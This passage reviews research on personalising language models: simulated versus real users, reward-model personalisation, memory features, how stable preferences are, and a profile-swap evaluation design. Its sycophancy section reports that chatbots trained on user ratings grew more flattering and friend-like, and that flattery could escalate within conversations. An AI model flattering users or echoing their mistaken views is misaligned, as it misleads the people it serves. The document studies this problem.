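Other studies have a language model play each user from a written description. PRISM-X (Kirk and colleagues) tested this by bringing back 530 PRISM participants to talk to four chatbots and rank them, then having GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. Overall, the simulated users' scores for the chatbots correlated almost perfectly with people's (0.98 or 0.99), but they were much worse at predicting individual preferences. GPT-4o picked a participant's favourite chatbot 40.1% of the time when it read that person's real conversations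 and 32.3% when it held its own, against 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time.

GPT-4o also strongly favoured whichever chatbot came first. In its own conversations, it ranked the first chatbot best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2%, while participants ranked the chatbot in each of the four positions best between 23.2% and 28.6% of the time. When it judged the real conversations, it put the chatbot trained on pooled preferences above the personalised one, reversing the participants' order. The difference between those two chatbots was small, but it is the relevant one for personalisation. Kirk and colleagues used a simple role-play prompt with an older model, and better simulators may match people more closely.

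Balepur and colleagues found a similar mismatch with a tool that writes research reports and suggests ways to tailor them. With simulated users, a language model preferred the personalised suggestions to generic ones more than 90% of the time. Five people who tried an early version liked the two kinds about equally often. In later interviews, 21 researchers were satisfied with 73% of what the tool produced. Their complaints included profiles that overstated their expertise and suggestions that narrowed the report too much. The automatic tests had missed all nine of the most common problems. Four language models were given the same information as the researchers, along with definitions of the problems, but they couldn't predict dissatisfaction better than a rule that always gives the most common answer.

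### How much the gain depends on disagreement

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong and colleagues compared eight ways of predicting users' choices, most of them built on Llama 2 7B. They included a pooled reward model, a separate reward model for each user, and a shared model with the user's identifier in the prompt. Another method, which they call a personalised reward model, learns a vector for each user alongside the shared weights, and another puts the user's three most relevant past choices in the prompt. They also tested variational preference learning and group preference optimisation (GPO), which trains a small network across many users to predict choices from a few examples.

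The three datasets differ greatly in how much their users disagree.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs on which anyone disagreed | Pairs on which at least 30% opposed the majority | How often each user agreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 annotators | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

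The last column roughly shows how much personalisation could gain. A shared model that learned the majority's choices perfectly would be right for a P-SOUPS user only 51% to 59% of the time. These simulated users are perfectly consistent, so a perfect personal model would gain at least 41 points. For the Reddit annotators, such a shared model would be right 81% to 87% of the time. If people are at most 90% consistent, as Dong and colleagues estimate, personalisation could add at most 3 to 9 points.

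Personalisation helped most on P-SOUPS, a dataset built from opposing tastes. On the Reddit summaries, the only dataset with real people, all the methods did about equally well except the one that retrieves past choices, which did about as well as guessing on every dataset. The paper's headline figure of up to 36% is the difference between methods when users strongly disagree, not the gain a typical person would get over a shared model.

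The personalised reward model was the most accurate on all three datasets, and beat separate models by up to 6%. More data generally helped, but only for methods that could represent the disagreement. GPO and the model that reads the identifier didn't improve on P-SOUPS as the number of choices grew.

GPO did better with new PersonalLLM users. Given 30 to 300 choices from each user, it came close to the accuracy of separate models trained on the full data. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using the pooled reward model.

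Average results hide the user who has most to gain from personalisation. One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, so the pooled model was usually wrong about that user. A separate model captured this user's unusual taste well. The personalised reward model did better on average but captured that taste only partly. This is the strongest evidence in the paper for Gârbacea's concern about minorities, although this user was a reward model rather than a person.

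Dong and colleagues also tested whether personalising a reward model harms its other abilities, an effect they call a personalisation tax. They took a reward model that was already good at judging safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it on individual users' choices. On P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, it became better at predicting those choices but up to 20% worse on a standard test of safety and reasoning. On the Reddit data, little changed.

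This result suggests that fine-tuning a reward model can damage what it already does well unless those abilities are protected. The test measured how a reward model scores answers, so it doesn't show that a personalised chatbot would give unsafe answers 20% more often. The baseline was also the model before fine-tuning, so some of the loss may come from training on narrow data, which could harm a pooled model too. A developer could reduce the risk by using a separate reward model for safety that no user's choices can alter.

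### Ratings by people who are not the user

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, June 2026) draws on 550 conversations by 50 users, taken from existing datasets. The real conversations among them came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, where the researchers treated each internet address as one user. Three paid annotators, who were not the people in the conversations, judged three stages of personalisation.

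In the first stage, a language model read the conversations and listed facts about each user. The annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the facts from real conversations compared with synthetic ones. More than half of the doubtful facts were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that someone was learning French. Others mistook details of the task for facts about the user, such as listing five years of marketing experience for someone who had asked for a fictional cover letter. A small classifier trained on the annotators' judgements caught most of these errors. When the language model revised the facts that the classifier had flagged, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to over 90% in a test on 250 facts.

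In the second stage, annotators and language models selected the facts that should affect the answer to a new prompt. The annotators selected about 20% of the facts, and the models selected 40% to 60%. Before further training, one small model selected a user's creativity as relevant to an explanation of the difference between a mode and a scale in music. Training on the annotators' selections raised its precision from 0.27 to 0.61.

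The third stage compared generic answers with answers that used the facts the annotators had judged relevant. On a scale where 3 means no preference, the personalised answers averaged 3.18, and 54.6% of them were rated no better than the generic ones (3 or lower). When language models rated the same answers, the averages were 3.4 to 4.0. Several of the models gave higher scores to answers that mentioned a fact outright, with an opening like "Given your interest in machine learning", but this made little difference to the annotators' ratings.

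Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models to predict the annotators' ratings. The models' rankings of the answers correlated with the annotators' at only about 0.3, but the annotators' own ratings correlated with one another at just 0.325. If each rating combines a shared opinion with independent noise, a fourth annotator's ratings would correlate at about 0.44 with the average of the other three. The reward models were therefore not far behind another human judge, and the low agreement among annotators was a bigger problem than the models' own errors.

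Outside judges know only a list of facts about the user. An annotator who reads that someone is a Java developer has to guess what Java developers like, and may rely on her own taste instead. In an extreme case, the 2026 study *From Feelings to Metrics* found that pairs of people judging answers to personalised prompts agreed on which answer was clearer no more than chance would predict, though agreement varied widely between pairs.

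Outsiders can also agree and still be wrong about the user. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a language model and nine computer science students read the same user profile before choosing the more personalised and useful of two answers. The model matched the students' majority choice 90% of the time. This shows that the model can stand in for the students, but not that the person behind the profile would choose the same answer. Zhang and colleagues write that the user should ideally be the judge.

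### People judging models adapted to themselves

PRISM-X meets that standard. Its participants judged four chatbots without knowing which was which, about two years after giving the ratings used to train two of them. The first was the original Llama 3.1 8B, and the second was that model trained further on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings. The third used the same model and data but was also adapted to each participant. It placed ten learned vectors in front of every prompt, made by mixing components shared by all users, with mixing weights specific to each participant. During training, each choice counted partly as that participant's and partly as a generic user's. The fourth chatbot had a description of the participant in its prompt.

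Each participant talked to all four about their values, a controversial subject, their emotional wellbeing and a topic of their choice. The table compares the chatbots with the original model on ratings from 0 to 100 and on what people said they would pay.

| Chatbot | Favourite after one reply | Rating | Weekly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
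| Original model | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Personal description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Pooled training alone achieved three-quarters of the gain in ratings. Personalisation added a statistically significant 1.46 points out of 100. When participants ranked the chatbots after full conversations, the rankings of the two trained ones did not differ significantly.

The small difference has several possible explanations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share many preferences, and that the pooled model may already have picked up what suits people who ask certain kinds of question. Each participant had also rated only a few dozen replies, all of them short, so personalisation might help more with a larger dataset. But the personalised and pooled chatbots also had different training objectives, so personalisation may not account for all of the 1.46 points.

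The poor result for prompting is easier to explain, because the prompted chatbots wrote the shortest replies and people strongly favoured longer ones. An extra 100 characters in the first reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. The prompted models were also small and open-weight, with simple prompts, so the study provides little evidence about the memory features of the best commercial chatbots.

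*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested more recent models. In this October study, 87 people used their own ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile and a list of recent questions, then compared answers written with and without their memories. The same model wrote both answers, so the answer without memories is the shared baseline.

| Instruction or model | Preferred memory | Preferred no memory | No preference |
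|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2, where relevant | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, where relevant | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, where relevant | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |

On average, memories made no clear difference to how much people liked the answers, and pushing the models to use them more made people like the answers less. But the average combines two models whose users mostly preferred memory with one whose users clearly didn't. How a model uses memories seems to matter at least as much as whether it has them. For each person, the researchers chose the 15 questions out of 100 where memory changed the answer most, so the percentages don't describe everyday use.

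When participants had a strong preference, a simple model trained on other participants' choices predicted it 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for a language model without that training. The trained model learned when people in general welcome personal details, which is a shared preference about personalisation that developers can learn from pooled data.

### Whether preferences last

The accuracy of a personal model is limited by how consistent the person's judgements are. Ten participants in the memory study returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called their preference strong, and 59% when they had called it slight.

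These numbers imply a limit on any personal model. Suppose a person has one true favourite in each pair and picks it with the same probability $p$ on both occasions. The two choices then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.68, \qquad \text{so } p = 0.8$$

Even a perfect model of a person's taste would predict only 80% of their choices. The real limit may be somewhat higher, because the study counted a change to "about the same" as a disagreement. The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only ten people.

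People's general statements seem to last much longer. When PRISM participants saw the instructions for AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, although the share using language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. Just under half chose to edit their text, mostly making small changes. But agreeing with one's own earlier words is easier than making the same choice twice, and a sentence such as "be honest and polite" allows many different choices. Neither study tested whether people repeat particular choices after several weeks.

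People sometimes rate replies inconsistently because they have no preference to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant rated the same reply to the same prompt differently. In 57% of them, the content gave no plausible basis for a stable preference. In another 32%, people could reasonably judge the reply by more than one standard. One participant scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. The 57% and 32% figures cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common inconsistency is. But they suggest that a system should give little weight to a single choice, especially on a subject the user doesn't care about.

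### Sycophancy

People may also prefer an answer because it flatters them. In PRISM-X, a language model scored the chatbots' replies from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two chatbots trained on PRISM ratings scored 0.50 points higher than the other two on sycophancy and 0.63 points higher on the inclination to act like a friend. Pooled training was enough to raise both scores, so the result doesn't show that personalisation makes sycophancy worse.

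Participants gave higher ratings when these traits were stronger. With reply length and the other traits held constant, each additional point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher. An increase of 0.50 would account for about 1.1 points, a noticeable part of the four to six points gained from training. Specificity had a stronger association, at 4.88 rating points per point on the scale. These are correlations. The ratings also came soon after conversations as short as two minutes, so they don't show whether people would still be pleased after a model had agreed with them for months.

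Sycophancy can also grow within a conversation. When a participant's message was more sycophantic than usual, the chatbot's next reply tended to be too, and the reverse also held. With simulated users, the chatbot instead became less sycophantic after a sycophantic message, so a developer who tested only with them would miss this escalation.

There is less evidence on personalisation itself. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to compare generic and personalised answers of similar length. Personalised answers were more emotionally aligned with the user, while the effect on the model's independence of judgement depended on its role. In the other studies, language models were poor at predicting what people thought of personalised answers, so people should make the same comparison before anyone relies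 on the result.

### Swapping two people's profiles

In the small human studies of PReF and FSPO, people may have preferred the personalised answers because those answers suited them individually or because the answers were better in general. Researchers can separate these explanations by giving each of two people the answer written for the other.

Suppose a physician and a patient ask the same question about a pathology report. Each rates three answers from 0 to 100 without knowing which answer is which.

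| | Shared model's answer | Answer for the physician | Answer for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's rating | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Patient's rating | 65 | 85 | 75 |

Both prefer their own answer to the shared model's, by 20 and 10 points, and an ordinary study would report that personalisation worked. But the patient likes the physician's answer even more than her own. If $s_{ij}$ is person $i$'s rating of the answer written for person $j$, the average advantage of a person's own profile is

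$$G = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{AA} - s_{AB}) + (s_{BB} - s_{BA})\big]$$

In this example, $G = \tfrac{1}{2}[(70 - 60) + (75 - 85)] = 0$, because the physician and the patient both rated the answer produced with the physician's profile 10 points higher. If the patient had rated that answer 60 instead of 85, $G$ would be 12.5. Comparing each person's ratings only with their own removes the effect of one person giving higher ratings than the other.

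The labelling experiment in *Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression* included a control of this kind. None of the four chatbots in PRISM-X used another participant's vectors, but adding one that did would be simple in an experiment like it, because only the identifier would have to change.

The test still needs to include the shared model's answer. If the physician's profile makes the chatbot assume medical training, the patient may dislike the result even though her own profile adds nothing useful. $G$ would then be positive only because the wrong profile makes the answer worse. Personalisation has helped if people prefer the answer based on their own profile to both the shared model's answer and the one based on the other person's profile. The choice of pairs also matters, because two people with the same taste should be equally happy with either profile,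 however well the method works.

The swap controls for flattery that everyone enjoys, but not for flattery aimed at one person. A chatbot that has learned the patient's political views and echoes them will please her more than one that echoes the physician's. Researchers could check for this by including questions with known answers that a participant's profile shows she has wrong, and counting how often her own version of the chatbot agrees with her mistake.
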